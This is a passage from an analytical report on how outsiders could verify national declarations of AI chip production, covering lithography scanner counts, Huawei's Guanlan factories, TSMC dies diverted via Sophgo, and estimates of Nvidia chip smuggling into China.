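This is an upper limit, since a scanner can also print simpler chips or stand idle. A declaration above it would have to be wrong, but one below it could still leave out a lot of production.

Outsiders have three main sources for the number of scanners. ASML tells investors how many machines of each type it sells and how its sales divide among regions. Customs statistics show what crossed a border and its value, but usually not which factory bought it. SEMI, the equipment industry's trade association, publishes equipment sales by region in dollars. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024, and that China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from large foreign toolmakers,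 including ASML. Neither figure shows how many scanners are making AI chips.

The small lines in the table above would need between one and three scanners, plus any spares, based on two cases with assumed inputs. In an efficient factory, a scanner runs 70 per cent of the time at 250 exposures an hour and each finished wafer needs 40 exposures, so one scanner can process about 3,200 wafers a month. In an inefficient factory, a scanner runs half the time at 150 exposures an hour and each wafer needs 60 exposures, so one scanner can process about 900 wafers a month.

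A national count of scanners would have to be almost perfect to reveal a hidden line with only three. Suppose China had 200 suitable scanners and an analyst knew that number to within ±5 per cent, a 90 per cent interval of ±10 machines. The smallest hidden group the analyst could detect would be 20 machines, the full width of the interval. Under the two sets of assumptions, 20 scanners could process 18,000 to 64,000 wafers a month, enough for 2.2 to 7.6 million H100e a year at a 40 per cent yield. To detect three scanners, the analyst would need a count accurate to within 1.5 machines, or less than 1 per cent.

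The same stock of 200 could process at least 180,000 wafers a month if used only for 7-nanometre-class chips. That is four times the higher estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity, so a state could process many undeclared wafers without approaching the limit.

Spending figures don't help much more. If all the tools for a small line cost $500 million, again an assumption, they would account for 1.3 per cent of the $38 billion China spent in 2024.

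### Machines that the figures miss

An analyst also has to decide which scanners count as suitable. ASML's older NXT:1980 model can make 7-nanometre-class logic, according to Patel and colleagues, and the rules they described in 2025 allowed it into China, even to some SMIC sites. Even an accurate record of sales would miss upgrades made after delivery. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a Financial Times report from December 2025 that Chinese factories were upgrading older DUV scanners with second-hand components and outside engineers.

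Timing also makes the count harder. According to Patel and colleagues, matching Japanese and Dutch rules can follow new US equipment controls six months later or never, and Chinese companies use the interval to order years' worth of tools. A machine bought during that interval can sit in a warehouse and go into use long after the surge in imports has ended. Patel and colleagues add that a restricted tool can reach China through another country, because Japan and the Netherlands had no matching controls on re-exports.

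The recorded buyer of a tool may not be its final user. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's network bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but $7.3 billion of it in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest customer that year. They could attribute all that spending to the network, which suggests that a large programme is hard to keep secret. But they also think more than $30 billion of imported tools may have gone to users other than the stated ones, enough to equip 60 small lines at $500 million each. American officials can't easily check who is using the tools. In a letter quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP, members of Congress explain that visits need Chinese permission, can take weeks or months to arrange, and are escorted by security staff.

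Chinese-made chipmaking machines don't appear in China's import figures as finished tools. Chinese toolmakers supply etching, deposition and cleaning equipment, although the House committee judges that they lag behind foreign leaders in most categories. Lithography has been the largest gap. According to The Next Web's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*, SMIC and Huawei are testing a DUV scanner from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company. The scanner's German lenses could still show up in trade data, but they would be much weaker evidence than a complete imported scanner.

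A nuclear case gives an idea of how useful such clues are. Baker quotes an IAEA report on Syria, which the IAEA concluded had very likely tried to build a secret reactor. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a mineral used in radiation shielding. Syria said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. The Syrian agency stopped the deliveries after the suspected reactor building was destroyed. The contradiction strengthened the case against a site that inspectors already knew about. A scanner is a better clue than barite because it has fewer uses, but some of those uses are also legitimate.

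### What outsiders saw in Shenzhen

The most informative public case is a group of factories in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. In 2023, the chip industry warned of plants that had links to Huawei but carried other companies' names. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* mentions rumours from that year of five plants in all. Specialist analysts published a study of Huawei's factory network in autumn 2024. On 5 May 2025, the Financial Times identified three sites in Guanlan, according to Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production*.

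The newspaper compared satellite images from 2022 and April 2025. According to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China*, the images show large factories in the same distinctive style, built quickly after work began in 2022. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei costruisce fabbriche segrete di chip per combattere le sanzioni statunitensi* reports that two of the three were complete by 2024. The newspaper therefore published its account about three years after construction began and at least four months after two of the factories were finished.

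Images alone would not have shown who controlled the sites. The Financial Times also relied on people familiar with the projects and on visits near the factories. Two of the sites formally belong to the companies SiCarrier and SwaySure. Huawei denies links with both, but industry experts say it supports them with money, staff and technology. Huawei runs the third site, which was meant to make 7-nanometre phone processors and Ascend AI chips.

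The three factories look alike, but SiCarrier makes chipmaking equipment, SwaySure makes ordinary memory, and only the Huawei site was for advanced logic. An analyst who judged by the buildings' architecture alone could have wrongly counted three chip factories or three sources of AI chips.

The pictures could not show whether the logic process worked, how many wafers the plant would run, or how it would divide them between phones and AI chips. According to TrendForce's account of the report, some experts doubted that Huawei could catch up with the foreign leaders, given its limited manufacturing experience.

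Guanlan shows that a large new complex is hard to keep secret for long, but it doesn't give a detection probability, because calculating one would require knowing how many similar factories outsiders had missed. The owners also built new facilities near Huawei's headquarters, and a state trying to evade an agreement could choose a less conspicuous place.

### Whether a covert factory is realistic

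Researchers who study AI agreements generally consider a secret chip industry unlikely. Scher and Thiergart write that building a chip supply chain in secret "appears very difficult" and that international rules combined with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect one. They count fewer than 20 plants necessary for AI chip production. They estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people have the expertise to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip fabrication, and think a state would struggle to build advanced production without them.

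Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) similarly argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that a covert factory can't make frontier AI chips today because it would be too large and complex to hide, and they expect that to hold for the next few years. The risk grows as AI developers learn to do more with less computing, since a smaller and simpler factory could then supply enough chips for a violation. Even so, they expect a factory to remain easier to find than a hidden data centre large enough to matter, so the search for data centres would fail first.

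The argument is strong for a country starting from nothing and aiming for the best chips. Scher and colleagues point out that most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Those plants depend on ASML's EUV machines, which a secret buyer would struggle to get.

But China already has a 7-nanometre-class process that works without EUV. Its best chips are years behind Nvidia's, yet 130,000 of them equal 100,000 H100e. The expertise is spreading. SMIC developed its process in Shanghai, and its co-chief executive, Liang Mong-Song, has led an effort to repeat it at the company's Beijing plants, according to Nikkei Asia. Huawei has also given technical help to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. Copying a working process with engineers who already run it is less work than building a secret supply chain.

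Hua Hong also shows that a hidden line may not need a new factory. Until recently, its plants mostly made older chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a Reuters report that the group's subsidiary Huali was preparing a 7-nanometre line at its Shanghai factory, with unidentified suppliers. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* says the group can now reportedly make such chips and may reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. That output would be more than enough for the 100,000 H100e target. Satellite images may show little of a new line inside an existing plant, and Hua Hong's move to 7-nanometre chips became public through news reports.

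Keeping a line small and secret could still keep its yield low, because it would have fewer wafers on which to learn how to avoid defects and couldn't freely bring in outside engineers. At a yield of 18 per cent instead of 40, it would need more than twice as many wafers to make the same number of working chips. Its staff, builders and suppliers could also talk, as people did about Guanlan. This gives some support to Scher and Thiergart's confidence in human sources, but an analyst limited to public data has to wait until a source speaks to a journalist or a government releases what it knows.

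Factories are hard to monitor once they have spread, so several proposals focus on chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues suggest limiting sales of this equipment more strictly than sales of chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should at least keep the equipment out of countries unlikely to accept future verification, so that inspectors have fewer plants to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten would track the equipment as well as the chips. These measures would help with machines not yet delivered, but much less with those already in China, unless China agreed to declare them and let inspectors count them.

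### Noticing a factory and knowing what it makes

The first step in finding a hidden factory is recognising that a building is a chip factory, which depends more on the building than on the number of chips it makes. A large new complex may attract attention before it makes any wafers, while a line making 850 wafers a month inside an existing factory may never be noticed. Scher and Thiergart expect satellites to help detect the construction of chip plants, but they warn that data centres may be hard to tell apart from other industrial buildings in images. A small chip line in an ordinary-looking building could be hard to identify for the same reason.

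Under some nuclear agreements, inspectors can visit almost any place in the country to follow up on a suspicious image. Baker notes that they can then wipe surfaces and look for particles of nuclear material. But an AI chip leaves no radioactive trace to distinguish it from a phone chip.

The second threshold is knowing how many AI chips the factory makes, which is what a declaration would state. Suppose outsiders learned that Hua Hong's new line processed exactly 3,000 wafers a month. The line would make no AI chips if every wafer carried phone chips, but if every wafer carried dies like the 910C's, it could supply about 160,000 H100e a year at an 18 per cent yield or about 530,000 at 60 per cent. So even with an exact wafer count, a state could declare almost any number between zero and about 530,000 H100e a year.

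It is easier to verify that a factory has closed than that it is obeying limits on what it makes. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a plant has shut down. Full power use at a plant that should be idle is suspicious whatever it produces, but a plant allowed to make phone chips has a legitimate reason to use that much power. Scher and colleagues recognise this difficulty in their fallback proposal, a ban on all new AI chips, which would still require someone to check that the remaining factories were making only other kinds.

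A teardown can identify a chip, but only after somebody obtains it. One teardown of a Huawei 910C found logic dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from Korean suppliers, according to Epoch AI. It showed where the parts came from, but not how many chips Huawei had made with them. If a state kept the output of a hidden line in its own data centres, outside engineers might never have a chip to open.

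## Checking the thresholds against diversions that happened

The largest known diversion of AI chip parts was discovered because a research firm bought a Huawei card and took it apart. The logic die inside came from TSMC, which American export rules had barred from supplying Huawei since 2020. No agreement required anyone to declare those dies, so the case can't be used to test a declaration directly. But analysts have since estimated the size of this diversion and of several smuggling schemes. Those estimates can be used to check whether the thresholds worked out so far are low enough to catch diversions of a realistic size.

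### TSMC's dies in Huawei's chips

The research firm was TechInsights, a Canadian company that analyses chips. According to heise online's *Surprise*, it bought an Atlas 300T A2 accelerator card and ground down its Ascend 910B processor. Earlier reports had credited SMIC with making that chip. In October 2024, TSMC told the US and Taiwanese governments that a chip it had made for a customer might have reached a restricted company, according to TSMC's annual report, cited in Taipei Times (2025).

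The customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the cryptocurrency company Bitmain. TSMC stopped supplying it, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*, and Sophgo denied any direct business link with Huawei. The US Commerce Department investigated, and sources told Reuters it found that Sophgo's chip matched the one in the 910B (*TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, carried by Claims Journal, 2025).

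Accounts differ on who first detected the diversion. Evertiq reports that TSMC warned the two governments after the teardown. Shilov writes in *TSMC reportedly uncovers Huawei's plot to circumvent US export controls* that the design's similarity to the older Ascend 910 triggered an alert in Taiwan. In both accounts, somebody had to examine the chip or its design. TSMC had the design and the orders, and had made the original Ascend 910 for Huawei, yet it still made millions of the dies. One reason, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, is that chipmakers relied on customers' own statements about what their chips could do. A US rule of January 2025 requires vetted designers or packaging companies to vouch for the chips' capabilities instead. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that Huawei was still getting network switches and server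 processors from TSMC through shell companies.

Published counts of the dies range from more than 2 million to nearly 3 million. CSIS reports in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that government officials told it there were more than 2 million and that Huawei had all of them. BusinessWorld's *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe* reports that Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, put the number that matched Sophgo's design at nearly 3 million. Patel and colleagues give more than 2.9 million.

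The value of the order is consistent with either count. Reuters' sources expected a fine of $1 billion or more, and the rules allow up to twice the value of the transactions, so a fine that large would require sales of at least $500 million. Epoch AI also puts Huawei's purchases through Sophgo at about $500 million. At an assumed price of $10,000 per wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, enough for about 4 million dies of the Ascend's size. Two million good dies would then mean a yield of 50 per cent, and 2.9 million a yield of 73 per cent, both believable for a mature process.

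A 910B uses one of these dies and a 910C uses two. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75 per cent of 910Cs survived packaging. If Huawei put all the dies into 910Cs, 2 million dies would make about 750,000 working chips and 2.9 million would make about 1.09 million. Those chips would equal roughly 580,000 to 830,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for everything Huawei produced in 2025.

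### Why the totals would have missed it

Sophgo's order was a small part of TSMC's business. TSMC's revenue in 2024 was about $90 billion, and roughly a sixth of its wafer revenue came from 7-nanometre chips, the type Sophgo ordered. If all $500 million fell in that year, as Epoch AI's dating suggests, the order made up about 0.6 per cent of TSMC's revenue and 3 to 4 per cent of its 7-nanometre sales. Reuters says the chips were made "in recent years", and if the order was spread over a longer period, its share of each year's sales would be smaller.

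TSMC also booked the sale, so its accounts contained nothing false. To find the order, an outsider would have had to estimate what all the other customers bought at 7 nanometres and notice that TSMC had sold more. If the outsider knew the price of a 7-nanometre wafer about as precisely as Epoch AI knows that of a 3-nanometre one ($17,000 to $22,000), the excess would have to be 29 per cent for the test to detect it 95 per cent of the time, even with everything else known exactly. Sophgo's order was about an eighth of that.

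Epoch AI's component balance would not have included these dies, because it covers only TSMC's 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre wafers. If Huawei packaged the dies in China, as seems likely, they didn't use TSMC's CoWoS lines either. Only the stockpiled Korean HBM would have shown up in that dataset.

Before the teardown, an analyst might have counted Huawei's finished 910Bs accurately and still believed that SMIC had made their dies. If an agreement had required each country to declare the dies made in its own factories, China could truthfully have left these out. Taiwan would have had to declare them, but might honestly have repeated whatever description Sophgo had given.

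TechInsights also found TSMC dies in multiple samples of the 910C in a later teardown, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Notebookcheck reports that TSMC said the die was the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a newer one. This is consistent with Huawei using up a stockpile.

Teardowns also have a detection threshold, but it depends on the number of chips examined, not on the error in an estimate. If 10 per cent of the cards on sale contain a forbidden die, an analyst who buys 29 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the share is 50 per cent, five cards are enough. These sample sizes are the same whether the producer made 10,000 chips or 10 million. Teardowns are much less useful for estimating how many cards contain such dies. If three randomly bought cards all contained TSMC dies, the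 analyst could say with 95 per cent confidence only that at least 37 per cent of the cards on sale did.

### How many chips Huawei makes

The stockpiled dies also complicate estimates of Huawei's chip output. Most analysts roughly agree on how many 910Bs it made in 2024. Epoch AI cites estimates of about 400,000 from the Chinese news site 36kr and 450,000 from both SemiAnalysis and the brokerage Bernstein. The Financial Times reported only 200,000. Patel and colleagues estimate 507,000 Ascends for the year, including an early batch of 910Cs.

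The estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four. The H100e figures in the table below use Epoch AI's conversion rates, about 0.35 for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C. Epoch AI's own row is its published result.

| Source | 910B | 910C | Total chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues (SemiAnalysis) | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 550,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 (450,000–620,000) |
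| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| Bloomberg | – | 300,000 | – | 230,000 (910C only) |
| US Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 | 70,000–150,000 |

Epoch AI's interval is narrower than the range of its sources' estimates, and contains the SemiAnalysis figure but neither Bernstein's nor the Commerce Department's. Epoch AI relied on SemiAnalysis for the 910C because that estimate was far more detailed and Epoch AI had seen the others only in press reports. That is a reasonable way to choose a best estimate, but the resulting interval mostly reflects uncertainty within SemiAnalysis's account and leaves out much of the chance that the account is wrong.

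The threshold depends heavily on which interval is used. With Epoch AI's interval, a producer that declared 530,000 H100e would have to hide about 200,000 more (roughly 260,000 910Cs) for the test to catch it 95 per cent of the time. If the interval instead ran from the Commerce Department's figure to SemiAnalysis's, true output would have to be more than three and a half times the declared amount.

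Some of the disagreement may come from counting different things. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain, which would exclude any with a TSMC die or Korean memory. The stockpile was large enough to explain the gap between 200,000 and 805,000 chips. If the additional 605,000 chips were all 910Cs, they would have needed about 1.6 million dies at a 75 per cent packaging yield. If Huawei started with 2.9 million dies and used them for all of its 2024 production, it would still have had about 2.2 million left.

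Patel and colleagues don't accept that SMIC was so limited. They calculate that a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity could yield more than a million dies, and they expected it to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. Many of those dies would have had to wait for memory. So even if the two totals for finished chips can be reconciled, the American government and SemiAnalysis may still disagree about how much China could make by itself.

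A state accused of under-reporting could exploit this. If China had declared 200,000 Ascends for 2025 and SemiAnalysis was right about the true number, a test based on Epoch AI's estimate would easily have flagged the declaration. But China could have replied that the US government had published the same figure. The dispute would then have been more about which chips count as domestic than about the estimate's margin of error.

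Analysts' estimates can also differ more in computing power than in number of chips. Bernstein's and SemiAnalysis's estimates are 15 per cent apart in chips but more than 40 per cent apart in H100e, because they divide the total differently between the two chip models. The chips' speeds are also uncertain. Published figures for versions of the 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so even with an exact count of 910Bs, their combined computing power would be uncertain by a factor of 1.4. This helps explain why Epoch AI's 2024 interval, 130,000 to 240,000 H100e, is proportionally wider than its 2025 interval, although analysts agree more closely on the number of chips for 2024.

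Huawei has not released its own figure against which analysts' estimates could be checked, as Nvidia did for Blackwell and Amazon did for Trainium2. The comparison therefore shows how closely the analysts agree, but not whether any of them is right.

Differences in scope also explain most of the gap between the 2026 estimates. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascends but expects only about 240,000 of them to use Chinese-made HBM, close to the 250,000 to 300,000 that Patel and colleagues thought such memory could supply. The rest are 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and 80,000 950DTs with newly smuggled HBM.

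Epoch AI also notes that its total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the 750,000 950PRs in the total come from a press report of Huawei's own plans. A verifier who used the estimate to check Huawei's declaration would partly be checking it against those plans. Market shares don't provide an independent count either. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports a TrendForce forecast that Chinese chip suppliers will take 56 per cent of the country's AI server market in 2026, up from 46 per cent. Converting that share into a number of chips would require knowing the size of the market and the price of each chip.

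### Chips smuggled to China

Smugglers divert Nvidia's chips after they are sold, so production totals would not reveal the diversion. But the smuggling estimates still show how investigators find hidden chips and how many they may miss.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. Its median, 660,000, is about a third of China's AI computing power. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which is generally legal.

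Indictments and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips. Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of that. In the larger, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. Epoch AI converts this to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. The indictment specifically alleges that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, though it also alleges that most of the front company's orders went there.

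The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and resembles a nuclear material balance. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's inspectors had listed equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at its sites. The difference of 50,000, or 37 per cent of the imports, is much too large to be an error in counting servers one by one. But inspectors could have missed chips for innocent reasons, and Epoch AI allows that none of the 50,000 may have reached China. Outsiders also couldn't have calculated the difference from public data alone, because one of the two figures came from Nvidia's own inspections.

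American officials had started looking earlier. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say that Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. Commerce asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that Bloomberg later found Megaspeed had imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off. These chips may not have come directly from Nvidia, since Megaspeed also bought from a server maker. Import records were a good check here because they named the company that received the goods.

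Nvidia's published accounts provide only weak evidence of diversion. CSIS notes that Nvidia billed 18 per cent of its revenue to Singapore in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 but shipped goods worth only 2 per cent there. Applied to data-centre sales alone, that difference would be more than $18 billion, over seven times the value of the Supermicro case. Multinational companies often pay through an office in one country for equipment they use in another, which probably explains most of the difference. A smuggling scheme of a few billion dollars could easily go unnoticed within it.

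### Estimating the smuggling that nobody found

Epoch AI estimates the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. One model starts with the documented cases, discounts them for allegations that may be false or overstated, and divides by the share of smuggling that investigators probably found. If they found a quarter of it, the model multiplies the discounted count by four.

Nobody knows the true detection rate. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 per cent and a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 80 per cent, partly by analogy with the detection rates it cites for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). Its resulting median estimate is about 530,000 H100e. With everything else unchanged, a detection rate of 10 per cent would give roughly 1.3 million and a rate of 80 per cent about 170,000.

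The other model starts with the market inside China. It multiplies the number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be about 200 to 12,000. It adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times found dozens of sellers, some of whom described orders of hundreds or thousands of chips. This model gives about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

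Epoch AI combines the models by averaging their simulated results, giving the documented cases more weight. This produces a narrower interval than either model alone, which is justified to the extent that their errors are independent, but both models use some of the same press reports. Five of the documented cases appear in both models, and the servers in the Supermicro indictment may include some that the Financial Times saw on sale in China.

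CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives an earlier estimate, which covers only 2024 and counts chips instead of computing power. The median is about 140,000 chips, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The researchers simulated the two smuggling routes they thought most likely. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers outside China. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies, order large numbers of servers and send some of them on, much as investigators suspect Megaspeed of doing. The researchers also found 132 Chinese online listings for controlled chips. The stocks stated in these listings implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but the researchers warned that this data was probably unreliable.

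For the same year, Epoch AI's median is 169,000 chips, with an interval of 66,000 to 440,000. The two medians are close, but Epoch AI borrowed much of its seller model from CNAS, so the agreement is not strong confirmation. The biggest difference is in the later period, where Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is 480,000 H100e, three times its 2024 figure. It rose because smugglers moved more chips and about half of them were the faster Blackwells.

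If an analyst used Epoch AI's interval to test a declaration of how many foreign chips China had received illicitly, the true amount would have to be about 5.5 times the declared amount for a 95 per cent chance of detection. The same calculation gave a multiple of 1.37 for Nvidia's Blackwell output in one quarter, which is far easier to measure than hidden trade because Nvidia publishes accounts.

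### What exposed the known cases

The next table compares the best-documented cases. For the smuggling cases, the share is a fraction of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at about 22 million H100e.

| Case | Reported size | Share | Period | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies ordered by Sophgo | 580,000–830,000 H100e if made into 910Cs | 3–4% of TSMC's 7 nm sales | Until October 2024 | Teardown, and possibly a design check |
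| Supermicro servers | 141,000 H100e | 0.6% | 2024–2025 | Federal investigation and indictment |
| Megaspeed's missing chips | 111,000 H100e | 0.5% | 2023–2025 | Commerce Department monitoring, then import records in the press |
| Black-market sales during the H20 ban | 44,000 H100e | 0.2% | April–July 2025 | Financial Times reporting |

The revenue method reliably detects an addition to a single quarter of Nvidia's Blackwell output only if it is at least 840,000 H100e, and even the TSMC case falls slightly short of that. It is about a sixth of the 4.9 million H100e that the memory balance needed. The investigators who found these cases had more specific evidence than a total, such as a card, a shipment, a server order or a seller willing to talk. That kind of evidence can expose a small scheme as well as a large one. In November 2026, for instance, records showed that Chinese universities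 on an American blacklist had obtained Nvidia chips (Yang, 2026, *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*).

Specific evidence can also be faked. CSIS cites an investigation by the news site The Information, which found that smugglers who were warned of an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and stuck them on other machines. Checking only the labels would not have revealed that the original servers were missing.

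Not all of these cases should count as failures of the totals, because nobody had declared a production figure for outsiders to test, and smuggling doesn't change production. Comparing supply with use might have worked in principle only in the TSMC case. The record is still discouraging, because a test based on Epoch AI's estimates would have flagged Amazon for Trainium2 chips that never existed and missed the dies that Huawei obtained.

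We know about these cases only because somebody found them, so it is hard to say what share of diversions public evidence reveals. Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If few do, the lake holds many fish that nobody has caught.

The same arithmetic can be applied to Epoch AI's diversion list, which contains about 157,000 chips, and its resale list, which contains about 33,000. If the lists share only the five cases that Epoch AI places on both, or about 9,300 chips, the implied total is around 560,000. If every chip on the resale list is also on the diversion list, the implied total is 157,000, which would mean that investigators have found them all. These totals are only illustrative, because the method assumes that the lists are independent and that every chip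 is equally likely to be found, and neither is true here. But they show that the estimate depends heavily on the overlap between the lists, which nobody has measured.

The known cases are also likely to be easier to find than undeclared production by a state. Smugglers have to advertise to find buyers, and selling controlled chips isn't illegal within China, so sellers talk to reporters. Huawei put its TSMC dies into cards that anyone with a supplier could buy. American prosecutors could question Supermicro's staff and demand Nvidia's records. A government that made chips in its own factories for its own data centres would need no sellers or foreign suppliers of finished chips, and could forbid its engineers to speak. The 25 per cent detection rate that Epoch AI assumes for smuggling would probably be too high for such a programme.

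## Combining the estimates when the producer is trying to hide

A secret chip programme might escape one kind of public evidence but still leave traces in several others. Analysts can detect smaller amounts of undeclared production by combining estimates based on sales, memory, packaging and equipment, and by repeating those estimates each year. Both steps help much less if the estimates share the same errors or the producer can influence them.

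### What extra estimates add

Suppose three analysts estimate one producer's output by different methods, and each estimate has a standard error (σ) of 20 per cent. If their errors are independent, the most precise way to combine them is to weight each estimate by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its standard error:

combined estimate = (E₁/σ₁² + E₂/σ₂² + E₃/σ₃²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + 1/σ₃²)

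combined σ = 1 ÷ √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + 1/σ₃²)

When the three estimates each have a standard error of 20 per cent, the combined estimate is their simple average. Its standard error falls to 11.5 per cent (20 ÷ √3) because one analyst's overestimate often cancels another's underestimate.

Errors with a common cause cancel less. Their correlation, ρ (rho), runs from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. For n estimates with the same σ and the same correlation between every pair:

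combined σ = σ × √((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) ÷ n)

The next table applies both formulas, with a 5 per cent false alarm rate.

| Estimates combined | Combined σ | Undeclared output caught 95% of the time, as a share of declared output |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 66% |
| Three, independent | 11.5% | 38% |
| Three, correlated at 0.7 | 17.9% | 59% |
| Any number, correlated at 0.7 | At least 16.7% | At least 55% |

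These thresholds apply to symmetric errors. If the errors are multiplicative, as they are in most chip estimates, the first three thresholds rise to 93, 46 and 80 per cent.

Three estimates correlated at 0.7 contain only as much information as 1.25 independent ones. An analyst who treats them as independent will set the alarm threshold too low and flag 14 per cent of honest producers instead of the intended 5 per cent.

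Nvidia's Blackwell chips show roughly how much combining the estimates could help. The detection threshold is 945,000 chips for the revenue method, which covers all sales up to October 2025, about 1.6 million for the 2025 packaging balance, and 1.9 million for the memory balance. If the errors in the three estimates were symmetric and independent, combining the estimates would lower the threshold to about 750,000 chips. If every pair of errors were correlated at 0.6 or more, the two weaker estimates should get no weight, and the threshold would stay at 945,000. The gain also depends on the hidden chips appearing in all three sources, and chips that Nvidia never sold would be missing from its revenue.

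### Why the estimates share mistakes

Epoch AI's component model takes its chip counts from its sales model, and Epoch AI warns that "any error there propagates downstream." If the sales model undercounts Nvidia's chips by 10 per cent, the component model also underestimates the memory and packaging they used, so the two results look consistent although both are wrong.

A verifier can break this link by starting the component balance from declared counts, but other links remain. Epoch AI's assumed price for Google's TPUs includes the cost of their memory. If the assumed price of memory is too high, the TPU price will be too high and the revenue method will count too few TPUs. The memory balance will also count too few, because each dollar of memory will seem to supply fewer chips. The link is weaker for Nvidia, since Epoch AI bases most of Nvidia's chip prices on reported selling prices.

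Analysts also rely on the same few research firms. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis as its source for Nvidia server prices, the cost of Amazon's Trainium2 and most of the detail behind its Huawei estimate, so a mistake by SemiAnalysis could affect several estimates that use different methods.

Nobody has measured the correlation between these estimates, so 0.7 is only an illustration. Measuring it would require many cases in which the true output later became known, and company disclosures have provided only a handful.

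### Counting what the buyers own

When a company sells its chips, outsiders can also try to add up what the buyers own. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. These figures appear to be in H100e, although the paper calls them chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100e, or roughly 25 per cent of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100e.

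Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and puts 3.36 million in a category called "Other", which mixes smaller known companies with unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could probably trace much of the 4.5 million too, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They treat this as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But they don't show how they get from 4.5 million to about a million, and their figures are about equally consistent with a remainder of 500,000 or 2 million.

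Much of "Other" probably has ordinary owners. It includes Tesla, which has disclosed 120,000 H100e, and dozens of smaller cloud companies. Epoch AI also notes that national AI projects outside the United States accounted for 15 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, mostly from countries such as Canada, France and the United Kingdom.

Smuggled chips could still account for the whole million H100e, which is well within Epoch AI's range for smuggling. That range assumes that none of the smuggled chips came from sales that Nvidia attributed to its largest customers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. At the power per chip that Epoch AI assumes for servers, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1 million H100e if the chips were all H100s, or 1.8 million if they were all B200s.

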